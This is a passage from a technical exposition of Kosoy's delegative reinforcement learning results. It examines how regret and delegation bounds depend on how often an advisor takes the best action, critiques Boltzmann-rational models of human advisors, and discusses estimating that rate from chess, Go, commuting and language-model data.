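The regret bound falls to zero as γ approaches 1, but slowly. The planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and it must become 16 times as long to halve the bound. The delegation bound grows with the fourth root of the horizon, because a longer horizon requires a smaller η, which makes the agent more cautious. A horizon 10,000 times as long allows only ten times as many delegations, so they become rarer as a share of all rounds.

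The designer must therefore fix the horizon in advance. An agent with η and T set for 10,000 rounds does not become more careful if it is later needed for a million.

The corollary has a further condition on the horizon, in addition to the requirement that γ exceed the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis:

1 − γ ≤ [(t̄ + 1)³ / (N² ln N)] × min(ε, 1/|A|)

Kosoy uses this to ensure that the prescribed interval T lasts at least one round. Once ε is below 1/|A|, the minimum horizon is proportional to 1/ε.

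### The price of a rarer best action

The table shows how the bounds change with ε when there are ten actions and everything else, including γ, stays the same. All figures are relative to an advisor with ε = 0.05.

| ε | 1/ε + \|A\| | Regret bound | Delegation bound | Minimum horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 2.4 | 14 | 50 |
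| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 4.3 | 78 | 500 |

The regret column is the fourth root of the factor by which 1/ε + |A| changes, and the delegation column is the cube of the regret column. The delegation column shows the change in the part of the delegation bound that depends on K, or equivalently how much K must grow to keep that part constant. When ε falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, a factor of 500, the regret bound rises only 4.3 times. Making the list of hypotheses 2.6 times as long would raise the regret bound by about the same factor, because the bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2).

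The small increase in the regret bound is somewhat misleading. For a fixed η, the limit on delegations would rise about 334 times, in line with 1/ε + |A|. It rises only 78 times in the table because Corollary 1 also raises η by a factor of 4.3. The agent therefore delegates less often than it otherwise would, but runs a greater risk of dropping the true hypothesis and entering a trap. A regret bound of 0.1 allows either a steady loss of a tenth of the reward or a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly all of it, and the difference would matter to someone using the bound for a surgical robot.

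A designer who won't accept a higher regret bound can use a longer horizon instead. If ε falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the horizon must be 334 times as long to keep the regret bound constant. The delegation bound grows by the same factor, so the agent asks in the same share of rounds as before, but must keep asking over the longer horizon.

A horizon can meet the minimum and still be too short for the guarantee to be useful. Regret on this scale cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. Take ten hypotheses, ten actions, t̄ = 1 and ε = 0.05, and assume for illustration that C is 1. The minimum horizon is then about 580 rounds, but the regret bound falls below 1 only when the horizon reaches about 138 million rounds. With ε = 0.0001, these figures become about 290,000 and 46 billion.

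All of these are upper bounds, and the true values may be far lower. On the pausing machine with γ = 0.9999, the agent wastes about 20 rounds before it learns the wiring, so its regret relative to the optimal policy is about 0.002. Corollary 1 bounds that regret by 0.67 times the unknown constant C. Kosoy reports no experiments, so there is no measurement of how the algorithm performs on harder problems or how strongly its performance depends on ε. The ratios in the table describe how the guarantee weakens, but they do not predict how many questions a particular agent will ask.

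Kosoy does not prove a lower bound either, but some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. On the pausing machine, any agent that refuses to gamble must wait until the advisor presses something other than c. If the probability of this were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the average wait would be 10,000 delegations instead of 20. Improving the algorithm cannot shorten this wait, but an advisor who pressed something other than c more often would.

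### A similar quantity in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to 1/ε. There, the learner cannot act or ask questions and has only a fixed record of what someone else did and what followed. It can do well only if the record contains enough examples of what the best policy would do. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

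C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / dᵇ(s, a) over all states s and actions a

Here d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and dᵇ(s, a) is the share of the record in which action a is taken in state s. If pressing b on a jammed machine makes up 20% of the best policy's behaviour but only 0.1% of the record, C* is at least 200. In a multi-armed bandit, which has only one state, C* is 1 divided by the probability that the recorded behaviour picks the best option, so it is 20 when that probability is 0.05 and 10,000 when it is 0.0001.

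Chen and colleagues show that the number of examples a good offline algorithm needs is proportional to C*, and they prove that no offline algorithm can do substantially better across all problems with a given C*. When the regret bound is held constant, Kosoy's delegation bound is proportional to 1/ε + |A|, so it grows at nearly the same rate.

If the record never contains something the best policy does, C* is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can then guarantee a better result than the recorded behaviour. An infinite C* corresponds to an advisor that never takes the best action.

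C* depends only on the states that the best policy visits, while Kosoy's ε is a minimum over all states, including those the agent may never reach. A gap in the record therefore doesn't increase C* if the best policy never visits the missing states. But C* can be large even if the people who produced the record always acted well, because they may seldom have been in the states that the best policy visits.

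An offline learner judges an action by its recorded results, which may be noisy, so it needs many examples and is cautious about rarely recorded actions. Kosoy's agent can learn from the advisor's choice itself. If the advisor presses a even once, the agent can work out how the pausing machine is wired, because it already assumes that the advisor never breaks the machine. An offline learner makes no such assumption about the people in its record.

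*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of coverage for language models that takes an average instead of the worst case. For each prompt, it divides 1 by the probability that the model gives an optimal response, which is the expected number of attempts until the model gives one. It then averages this number over all prompts. Suppose the probability is 0.5 for 999 prompts out of 1,000 and 0.0001 for the last. The average is about 12, whereas Kosoy's condition would require ε to be below 0.0001, so 1/ε would be at least 10,000. The average is a reasonable guide to total effort when failing on one prompt does not affect the others, but it is less suitable when the one difficult state contains a trap.

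Huang and colleagues also found that a model can lose good coverage during training. In a problem they constructed, the model starts with a coverage of at most 6, so it gives the optimal response at least one time in six. A basic training method then steadily raises the average reward while making the optimal response exponentially rare, and progress stalls. Kosoy's theorem excludes this by assuming that the advisor's policy never changes. An advisor that is still learning could satisfy the support condition at the start and violate it later, even as its average performance improves.

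## Modelling the advisor as a noisy maximiser

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses about how its advisor chooses actions. A designer who knows little about the advisor has to take these hypotheses from a general model of human choice, which in machine learning is usually the Boltzmann model. A Boltzmann-rational advisor takes every action with nonzero probability and better actions with higher probability. It therefore always meets the support condition but violates the safety requirement wherever an unsafe action exists.

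### The formula

The probability that a Boltzmann-rational advisor takes action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. This rule is also known as softmax. At β = 0 the advisor chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Only differences in value matter. If one action is worth d more than another, the advisor takes it e^(βd) times as often.

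Suppose three actions have values 1, 0.9 and 0. The second wastes some time but loses nothing in the long run, and the third leads into a trap. The last column of the table gives the probability that the advisor avoids the trap if the agent delegates 1,000 times in this state.

| β | Best action (1) | Wasteful action (0.9) | Trap (0) | No trap in 1,000 delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | practically 0 |
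| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 | 99.9998% |

### From Luce's axiom to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. This choice axiom implies that every option has a weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) explains that setting the weight to the exponential of the option's reward gives the Boltzmann formula.

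The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method, the multinomial logit model. In Access Magazine, McFadden credits Luce, Thurstone and Marschak, and starts from a population whose tastes differ, so people switch at different points as the cost of an option changes. The probabilities describe the population, so each person may be perfectly consistent. But an agent usually has one advisor. If 5% of surgeons favour the best technique and each surgeon always uses the same one, the logit model gives the best technique a probability of 0.05, but the probability for any particular surgeon is 0 or 1.

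In machine learning, the formula became popular as a way to infer what people want from what they do, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to taxi drivers. Many different preferences can explain the same routes, and real drivers do not follow any of them perfectly. The researchers therefore looked for the most random distribution over routes that matched the average features of the observed ones, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of turns. The solution is a Boltzmann distribution over whole routes. They fitted it to GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 further trips. Its most likely route matched the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

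*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the approach to many other kinds of human behaviour. A robot can treat a physical correction, an instruction or a press of its off switch as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches the robot off, for example, could have done nothing instead. A delegation fits this scheme easily because the options are the available actions. With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a special case of the same popular family of models.

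Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula for a person who settles for less than the best. If we know only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the most random distribution with that average is a Boltzmann distribution, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. In the three-action example, the average shortfall is 0.042 at β = 5 and 0.012 at β = 20. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes another derivation from Ortega and Braun, in which β is how much effort an initially indifferent agent can put into finding out which actions are good. On this reading, an advisor has a higher β when it has time to think.

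Both derivations assign the trap a positive probability regardless of how often people fall into traps. The most random distribution with a given average gives every action some chance of being chosen, so that probability reflects what the modeller does not know. A designer cannot estimate how often a surgeon makes fatal mistakes by fitting β to the surgeon's minor ones, unless the formula also holds for fatal mistakes.

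### Why the support condition comes free

The best action has the largest exponential in the sum. With |A| actions, the sum is therefore at most |A| times as large as the best action's exponential, so

P(best action) ≥ 1/|A|

for every β. A Boltzmann-rational advisor thus satisfies the support condition for any ε below 1/|A|. The sum 1/ε + |A| in Kosoy's regret bound is then about 2|A| at most. This assumes that the advisor plans far enough ahead. An advisor that applies softmax to its values over 50 rounds may rank the wrong action highest, like the one that never upgraded its machine.

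The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the best action is always the advisor's most likely choice. No value of β describes the pausing machine's advisor, which pressed the best button only 5% of the time. If the designer includes only Boltzmann-rational advisors in the hypotheses, they exclude every advisor that might violate the support condition.

The guarantee also depends on applying the formula to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues criticise this with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. If a driver applies softmax at each junction, the route that starts on its own road has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. In their own model, each route has a probability of one third. When predicting taxi routes, their model matched 79% of the distance, and the single-action model matched 77%.

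However, a distribution over whole routes does not guarantee the best action a probability of at least 1/|A|, because an action's probability is the sum over all routes that begin with it. Suppose one of two actions leads to a single route worth 1, and the other leads to a thousand routes worth 0.9 each. At β = 5, the first action is the best but has a probability of only about 0.0016. The support condition still holds, but ε would have to be far below one half.

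### Why the safety requirement fails

An exponential is never zero, so the advisor's support contains every action, including the unsafe ones that Kosoy's definition excludes. With β = 20 in the three-action example, the advisor still fails the requirement, even though it enters the trap only about twice in a billion choices.

The 2019 algorithm would fail if all its hypotheses described Boltzmann-rational advisors. Every action, including traps, would pass the agent's check for what the advisor might do, so the agent would never delegate. On the two-button machine, it would draw one of the two wirings at random, press the button that is best under that wiring, and break the machine half the time. This would happen even if the advisor had a β of 1,000, because the agent would never consult it.

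A simple fix is to apply softmax only to the safe actions and give the others zero probability. If a state has m safe actions, the advisor takes the best one with probability at least 1/m, so it meets both requirements. But the real advisor must then never take an unsafe action, so the designer has to assume the safety that the Boltzmann model could not guarantee.

### Letting β grow with the horizon

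Kosoy's 2017 essay on delegative inverse reinforcement learning, where only the advisor sees the rewards, keeps the positive probabilities and requires them to shrink as the horizon lengthens. Let t be the planning horizon in rounds, which corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), and let L(a) be the value that an action loses compared with the optimal one. An advisor is strictly β-rational if, for every action a and after every possible history,

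υ(a) ≤ exp(−βL(a)) × the probability of the advisor's most likely action

Here υ(a) is the probability that the advisor takes a. A softmax advisor satisfies this with equality. The condition only limits how often the advisor errs, so an advisor that always takes an optimal action also satisfies it, for every β. An action that loses value cannot be the most likely one, because the condition would require its probability to be smaller than itself. The most likely action is therefore optimal and has probability at least 1/|A|, as under softmax.

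Kosoy's theorem covers countable lists of hypotheses, each pairing an environment and its rewards with a β-rational advisor. If β grows faster than t^(2/3), some agent's regret relative to the optimal policy goes to zero as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true. For a finite list of N hypotheses, the proof constructs an agent that uses expected loss to decide when to delegate, whereas the 2019 algorithm checks for zero probabilities. In each round, the agent averages each action's loss over the hypotheses it has not dropped, weighted by its beliefs. It takes the action with the smallest average loss if that average is below 1/(βt^(1/3)), and otherwise delegates. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below.

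The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the agent's mistakes against the advisor's.

- The agent acts by itself in about t discounted rounds and expects to lose at most 1/(βt^(1/3)) in each, for a total of about t^(2/3)/β.
- The agent delegates at most about 20|A|² ln N × t^(2/3) times on average. In each delegation, the advisor's expected loss is at most |A|/(eβ), so the total is again proportional to t^(2/3)/β.

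The limit on the advisor's expected loss holds however bad the worst action is. An action that loses L has probability at most e^(−βL), so it adds at most Le^(−βL) to the expected loss. This product is largest when L = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ). For larger losses the product shrinks, because e^(−βL) falls faster than L grows.

The threshold contains t^(1/3) because that exponent balances the agent's own losses against the number of delegations. With a threshold of 1/(βt^c), the losses are of order t^(1−c)/β. The number of delegations is of order t^(2c), because the information in a delegation falls with the square of the loss the agent is trying to detect. The two totals grow at the same rate when 1 − c = 2c, so c = 1/3. The probability that the agent drops the true hypothesis is at most about N/t^(1/3), which goes to zero as t grows, for any advisor.

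### Kosoy's three-action example

In the essay's discussion thread, Kosoy illustrates the condition with an environment that has three actions. Action 0 leads into a trap where the agent never receives reward again. Action 1 earns nothing in the current round, and action 2 earns one unit. After action 1 or 2, the agent can choose again.

Action 0 loses all the value, and action 1 loses about 1/t of it. At t = 1,000 and β = 1,000, a softmax advisor takes action 0 with a probability of about e^(−1000), which is less than 10^(−400). It takes action 2 only e times as often as action 1, or about 73% of the time against 27%. The advisor is therefore almost perfectly safe but wastes more than a quarter of its rounds. If β grows only slightly faster than t^(2/3), the split between actions 1 and 2 approaches 50 to 50 as the horizon lengthens, and the advisor acting alone earns about half of the attainable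 value.

The agent starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three effects to the three actions. It cannot see the rewards, so it has to delegate, count how often the advisor takes each action, and repeat the most frequent one from then on. With a split of 73 to 27, 21 delegations identify the best action about 99% of the time, and the advisor wastes about six of them. The agent's value then approaches 1 as t grows.

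Counting takes much longer if β is near the minimum. The table shows roughly how many delegations the agent would need to pick the right action 99% of the time when β = t^(2/3), which is just short of the growth the theorem requires.

| Horizon t | β | Split between actions 2 and 1 | Delegations needed | Share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 2,200 | 220% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 50.25 to 49.75 | 220,000 | 22% |
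| 1 billion | 1 million | 50.025 to 49.975 | 22 million | 2.2% |

The number of delegations grows as t^(2/3), as Kosoy says of this example, so the fraction of rounds spent delegating shrinks as t grows. But with only 1,000 rounds, the agent would run out of time before it had learned anything reliable. The general bound is even weaker: with three actions and six hypotheses, it falls below one delegation per round only when t exceeds about 34 million.

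Much of this effort is needed because the agent cannot see the rewards. If it could, and knew that actions 1 and 2 were safe, it could try each once and compare the rewards.

### Must a soft maximiser eventually fall into the trap?

A reader of the essay objected that an agent which relies on a soft maximiser to avoid traps still has a positive probability of entering one, because the advisor takes every action with positive probability. If so, the agent's total regret relative to the optimal policy should grow in proportion to the time it runs.

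Kosoy replied that this is correct for a single fixed policy. If such a policy has a probability p of entering a trap, it loses at least about pt over t rounds, a constant share of the available reward. But the theorem is about a family of policies, with one agent policy and one advisor policy for each horizon t. The probability of entering a trap is a function p(t) that goes to zero as t grows, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. An agent designed for a million rounds has a more careful advisor than an agent designed for a thousand.

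The reader also asked why the agent would not always delegate, if every other choice risks an unlimited loss. Kosoy answered that losses are limited in this framework, because discounting and bounded rewards keep every value between 0 and 1. An agent that falls into a trap loses at most a fixed share of the total, so it can accept some risk of a trap as long as that risk shrinks to zero. An agent that delegated forever would lose about half the value in the three-action example.

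Kosoy's reply makes the argument consistent, but the advisor has to become more careful as the horizon grows. This is less odd than it sounds, because one unit of reward is worth only about 1/t on the scale used in the formula. An advisor that applies softmax to total reward in its original units, with a constant of 1 per unit, has β of about t, which grows faster than t^(2/3). Kosoy similarly observes that in environments where the reward depends only on the latest action and what follows it, an advisor that applies softmax to the next reward with a constant parameter is already "more rational" than the theorem requires. The condition requires the advisor to respond to how much is at stake in total, so that it avoids a trap more reliably when the trap would destroy a million rounds of reward than when it would destroy a thousand.

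The full definition also allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as someone tampering with the channel between it and the agent. The advisor may behave arbitrarily after such an event, but until then it must avoid corruption as if the worst possible policy would follow. It must also be possible to avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the value. Kosoy considers the required aversion much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to recognise it and carry on alone.

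A further result relaxes the assumption that the advisor knows the true environment. The advisor need only be β-rational with respect to its beliefs about that environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, the agent's expected value approaches the best that anyone could achieve given the advisor's beliefs. The agent can still fall into a trap that the advisor has no reason to suspect.

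### Are costlier mistakes always rarer?

Under the Boltzmann model, doubling the value lost by a mistake squares the ratio of its probability to that of the best action. This is plausible when people compare options deliberately, but it does not describe a slip of the hand. Suppose an advisor chooses perfectly except that once in a million rounds it presses one of three buttons at random. It then presses the trap with probability about one in three million, however much value the trap loses. If the trap loses all the value, the advisor's β cannot exceed about 15, and it does not grow with the horizon.

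With 220,000 delegations, as in the million-round row of the table, the agent would have a 7% risk of entering the trap through such slips. With 22 million, it would almost certainly enter the trap. The exponential formula omits errors whose rate does not depend on the stakes, but over a long enough horizon these errors determine whether the agent survives.

A given β also has no meaning until someone fixes the units of value, since multiplying all values by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. A designer can measure β in a test with small stakes and apply it to larger ones only if people respond to absolute differences in value. Choice experiments suggest that people's choices are more consistent across tasks when the range of possible outcomes is the same. Wilcox's 2011 contextual logit model therefore divides differences in value by the range of outcomes at stake. If an advisor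 behaves this way and the trap is always the worst outcome, the loss from the trap divided by the range is always 1. The advisor is then equally likely to choose the trap however much it would destroy, and β in Kosoy's sense remains constant.

### Duplicate options

Luce's axiom has a well-known problem with nearly identical options. If two routes are equally good, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the existing one reduces the probability of going left to one quarter.

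Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same routes plus two similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model, adjusted for the first group's preference, predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Their alternative, LESS, divides each option's weight by its similarity to all the options. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the result. The second group had only 37 people, so the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the exact form of LESS.

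Duplicate actions affect both requirements on the advisor. The lower bound of 1/|A| shrinks when the designer divides an action into several variants, even though the advisor has not changed. In the three-action example at β = 5, the modelled probability of entering the trap is 0.4%, but it rises to 30% if the designer lists 100 different ways of entering it, each with value 0. A surgeon has far more ways to harm a patient than to help one, but listing them does not make the surgeon more dangerous. Before fitting β, the designer should group actions that the advisor would regard as the same.

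### Advisors who make the same mistake again

The model also treats choices as independent, so an advisor that errs now is no more likely to make the same error next time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) instead assigns probabilities to entire policies, which allows for people who are consistently suboptimal and lets a program adapt to an individual within a short episode. In the paper's experiments, it predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann model. An agent that delegates can therefore give an action a positive probability before it meets its advisor, even if the particular advisor it gets has almost no chance of taking that action.

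Advisors may also be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes someone who applies softmax to their current estimates of the rewards or values, which approach the true ones over time. The total estimation error may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average error goes to zero. According to the paper, Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise rather than learning or exploration, and would describe exploration only if β also grew without limit.

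When the advisor's estimates are wrong, the lower bound of 1/|A| no longer holds. With three actions and estimates that are off by up to 0.1, the probability of the best action can fall to about 0.16 at β = 5 and to 0.009 at β = 20, because a higher β makes the advisor follow its estimates more closely, including the wrong ones. If β has to grow with the horizon, the errors must shrink at least as fast as 1/β to keep the best action's probability from approaching zero.

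For environments with several states, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* bounds the error in each state according to how often the learner has visited it. An advisor can therefore have accurate estimates for everyday situations and poor ones for an emergency it has never faced. Fitting β to its everyday choices would make it look highly rational, but that same β would make it more likely to act on its poor estimates in the emergency.

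## Estimating how often the advisor takes the best action

A designer has to estimate ε by counting how often the advisor takes the best action, because fitting β to the advisor's everyday choices does not give a reliable value. Counting works only if the designer already knows, from some source other than the advisor, which action is best. The designer also needs a separate count for each state, because ε has to hold in the worst of them.

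### What a count can show

Suppose a designer knows the best action in some state and watches the advisor make n independent choices there. If the advisor takes that action with probability p each time, the chance that it never does so in n choices is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the advisor never takes the best action in those n choices, the designer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 choices and 1% for 300.

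A run of misses, however long, gives no positive lower bound on p, because it is consistent with p = 0, the case that the support condition rules out.

One sighting of the advisor taking the best action proves that p is above zero but leaves its size very uncertain. With one sighting in n choices, the 95% lower bound on p is 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which is about 0.0005 when n is 100. The bound is about 0.02 for five sightings in 100 choices and about 0.039 for 50 in 1,000. So an observed rate of 5% may justify an ε of only 0.02 if the record is short.

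By the same arithmetic, if none of n choices is unsafe, the designer can be 95% confident that δ, the probability of an unsafe action, is below 3/n. Kosoy requires δ to be zero, which no finite record can establish. Even 3,000 safe choices are compatible with a δ of 0.001, and an advisor with that δ has a 63% chance of taking at least one unsafe action in the next 1,000 delegations.

An estimate of ε therefore takes four steps.

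1. List the states in which the agent may need help, including the rare ones.
2. Establish the best action in each state without relying on the advisor.
3. Record the advisor's choices in each state, under the conditions in which it will work.
4. Calculate a lower bound for each state, and set ε below the smallest.

The second step is usually the hardest.

### Why the advisor's choices are not enough

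Suppose an advisor presses button a 950 times in 1,000 rounds, b 50 times and c never. The advisor takes the best action about 95% of the time if a is best, and about 5% of the time if b is best. If c is best, there may be no positive ε. These counts are equally consistent with all three cases, and even a million more choices would not show which button is best.

A designer could assume, as the Boltzmann model does, that the most frequent choice is the best one, but this guarantees the support condition before anyone has collected any data. A weaker assumption is that the best action is among those the advisor has taken. The smallest observed frequency, here 0.05, then gives a rough estimate of ε. This assumption still excludes the most worrying case, in which the advisor overlooks c.

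An agent that sees rewards and trusts its advisor to be safe can find out whether a or b earns more. But it cannot try c, which might be a trap, so it cannot tell whether there is a better action that the advisor never takes.

### The rarest state sets the limit

A record of 10,000 choices might contain 9,990 from routine states and ten from an emergency. If the advisor takes the best action every time in the routine states and never in the emergency, its overall rate is 99.9%. The ten misses in the emergency are compatible with any probability from zero to about 26% of taking the best action there.

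Ordinary operation produces little data about rare states, where the designer needs it most. If a state comes up once in 10,000 rounds, the designer will see only about 100 of the advisor's choices there in a million rounds. The designer can stage rare states in a drill, but must then assume that the advisor would act the same way in a real emergency. Pooling data from similar states assumes that the advisor treats them alike.

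With many states, chance can also make a good advisor look bad. If an advisor takes the best action with probability 0.05 in each of 1,000 states and the designer watches 100 choices in each, the designer will never see the best action in about six states, so the lowest observed rate will be zero. The designer would need nearly 200 choices per state to have a 95% chance of seeing the best action at least once in every state, and many more to get a useful lower bound on its probability in each.

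### The cost of setting ε too high

Kosoy's agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so an overestimate of ε can make it drop the true one. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses and a threshold of 1%. Under hypothesis 1, b is the best action and the advisor takes it 5% of the time. Under hypothesis 2, b is a trap and the advisor never takes it.

With the same numbers as in the earlier calculation, the agent again drops hypothesis 1 after 90 delegations without b. If hypothesis 1 is exactly right, this happens only about 1% of the time.

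Suppose that b is the best action but the advisor takes it only once in 1,000 choices. The probability that the advisor never takes b in 90 delegations is 0.999⁹⁰, or about 91%. If that happens, the agent concludes that b is a trap and stops delegating. It then has no further chance to see the advisor take b, so it avoids b permanently. If the next-best action earns half as much, the agent's expected regret relative to the optimal policy is about 0.46, and a longer horizon does not reduce it.

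Kosoy's limit on the probability of dropping the true hypothesis would be 1% here, but it does not apply because neither hypothesis describes the real advisor. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% makes the agent wait for 135 delegations instead of 90, but reduces the probability of the error only from 91% to 87%.

A lower assumed probability does help. The table keeps the threshold at 1% and the advisor's real probability of taking b at 0.001.

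| Probability of b assumed in hypothesis 1 | Delegations without b before the agent drops it | Probability that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 458 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 4,593 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 45,949 | practically 0 |

The error rate depends on the ratio of the real probability to the assumed one. If the assumed value is twice the real one, the agent wrongly gives up on b about 10% of the time, and if it is ten times the real one, about 63% of the time. Underestimating the probability does not lead the agent to give up on b, but it can cause thousands of extra delegations when b is a trap. When in doubt, the designer should choose the lower value, provided that the extra delegations are feasible.

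### Chess endgames and perfect play

Chess endgames are one of the few areas where researchers can compare millions of human decisions with a known right answer. Computers have solved every position with up to six pieces by working backwards from final positions. The resulting tablebases list the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used them to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by players in top tournaments. The amateurs had three minutes each for a whole game.

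The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A perfect opponent never lets a player recover the better result, so a blunder corresponds to an unsafe action and the blunder rate to δ. The data also include many positions with only one sound move. That move is the best action, so the share of players who find it is the kind of figure a designer needs to estimate ε.

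In a simple model, a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. This model reproduces the overall pattern fairly well, and the best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The table applies the model to a position with 20 legal moves.

| Sound moves out of 20 | Amateurs choose a sound move | Top players choose a sound move |
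|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 44% | 84% |

If every blunder loses one unit of value, this is the Boltzmann model with a β of about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the top players. Unlike the usual Boltzmann model, it treats blunders that lose half a point the same as those that lose a whole point.

The position predicted blunders better than the player's rating did. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising this share by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did, although 600 points is a very large difference in skill. Players rated 2,700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1,200 did when 30% were. In a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, a program given only information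 about the position identified the blunders with 75% accuracy, while one given only the players' ratings reached 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An advisor's general reputation is therefore weak evidence about its choices in the most dangerous states. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so these were not deliberate sacrifices. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because they hesitated when they did not know what to do. A designer might use an advisor's hesitation to find states that need closer testing.

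These rates also pool many players, so they do not give the probability for any particular advisor, as with the surgeons in the logit example.

### Habits that are safe but not best

A familiar solution can stop people from finding a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave chess players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one.

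In one such problem, the researchers asked expert players for the shortest way to win. All the players quickly noticed the familiar solution, a five-move smothered mate in which a knight traps a king surrounded by its own pieces, but a shorter win was available. For the support condition, the smothered mate is safe because it still wins, but it is not the best action if an earlier win is worth more.

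People seem to abandon a habitual choice more readily when it is dangerous. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eye movements while they looked for a move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. When it was merely inferior, their attention stayed on the features of the position that suggested it. Experts like these could meet Kosoy's safety requirement and still fail the support condition, and a designer who tested them only for dangerous mistakes would not detect the failure.

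Everyday practice does not necessarily remove such habits. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied London Underground commuters before and after a February 2014 strike that forced many of them to try new routes. About one commuter in 20 kept the new route after the strike, according to the researchers' summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015).

Before the strike, a count of journeys would have been misleading. If a commuter takes the same route 500 times, the probability that they take any other route is below about 0.6%, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the usual route is the best one. During the strike, people compared the routes for themselves and some preferred the new one, which the count could not have shown. The one-in-20 figure does not measure how many commuters were originally on a poor route, because the strike did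 not lead everyone to try their best alternative.

Larcom and colleagues found larger effects in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, and concluded that the effort of searching for routes was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Consulting more advisors may not solve the problem, because people who rely on the same misleading map can all overlook the same route.

### When a whole profession shares a habit

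Go is a larger-scale example. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because AlphaGo's model of human play gave it a very low probability. An agent that learned only from watching professionals might have waited a very long time to see such a move.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, compared 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves that the program KataGo preferred. The quality of human play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose markedly.

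Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before such programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points. Memorising the computer's moves cannot fully explain the improvement, because quality also rose among moves that differed from the program's choice.

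Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in the game may have contributed. KataGo is also very strong but not perfect, unlike an endgame tablebase. Even so, the results suggest that professionals had been overlooking good moves for decades. A panel of top players in 2015 could not have provided the independent knowledge needed to estimate ε, because its members would have shared the advisor's habits.

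### Sampling a language model thousands of times

A language model can also serve as the advisor, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Unlike a human advisor, who remembers earlier answers, a language model can start afresh each time, so a designer can collect thousands of independent choices in the same state. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check independently which answers are correct.

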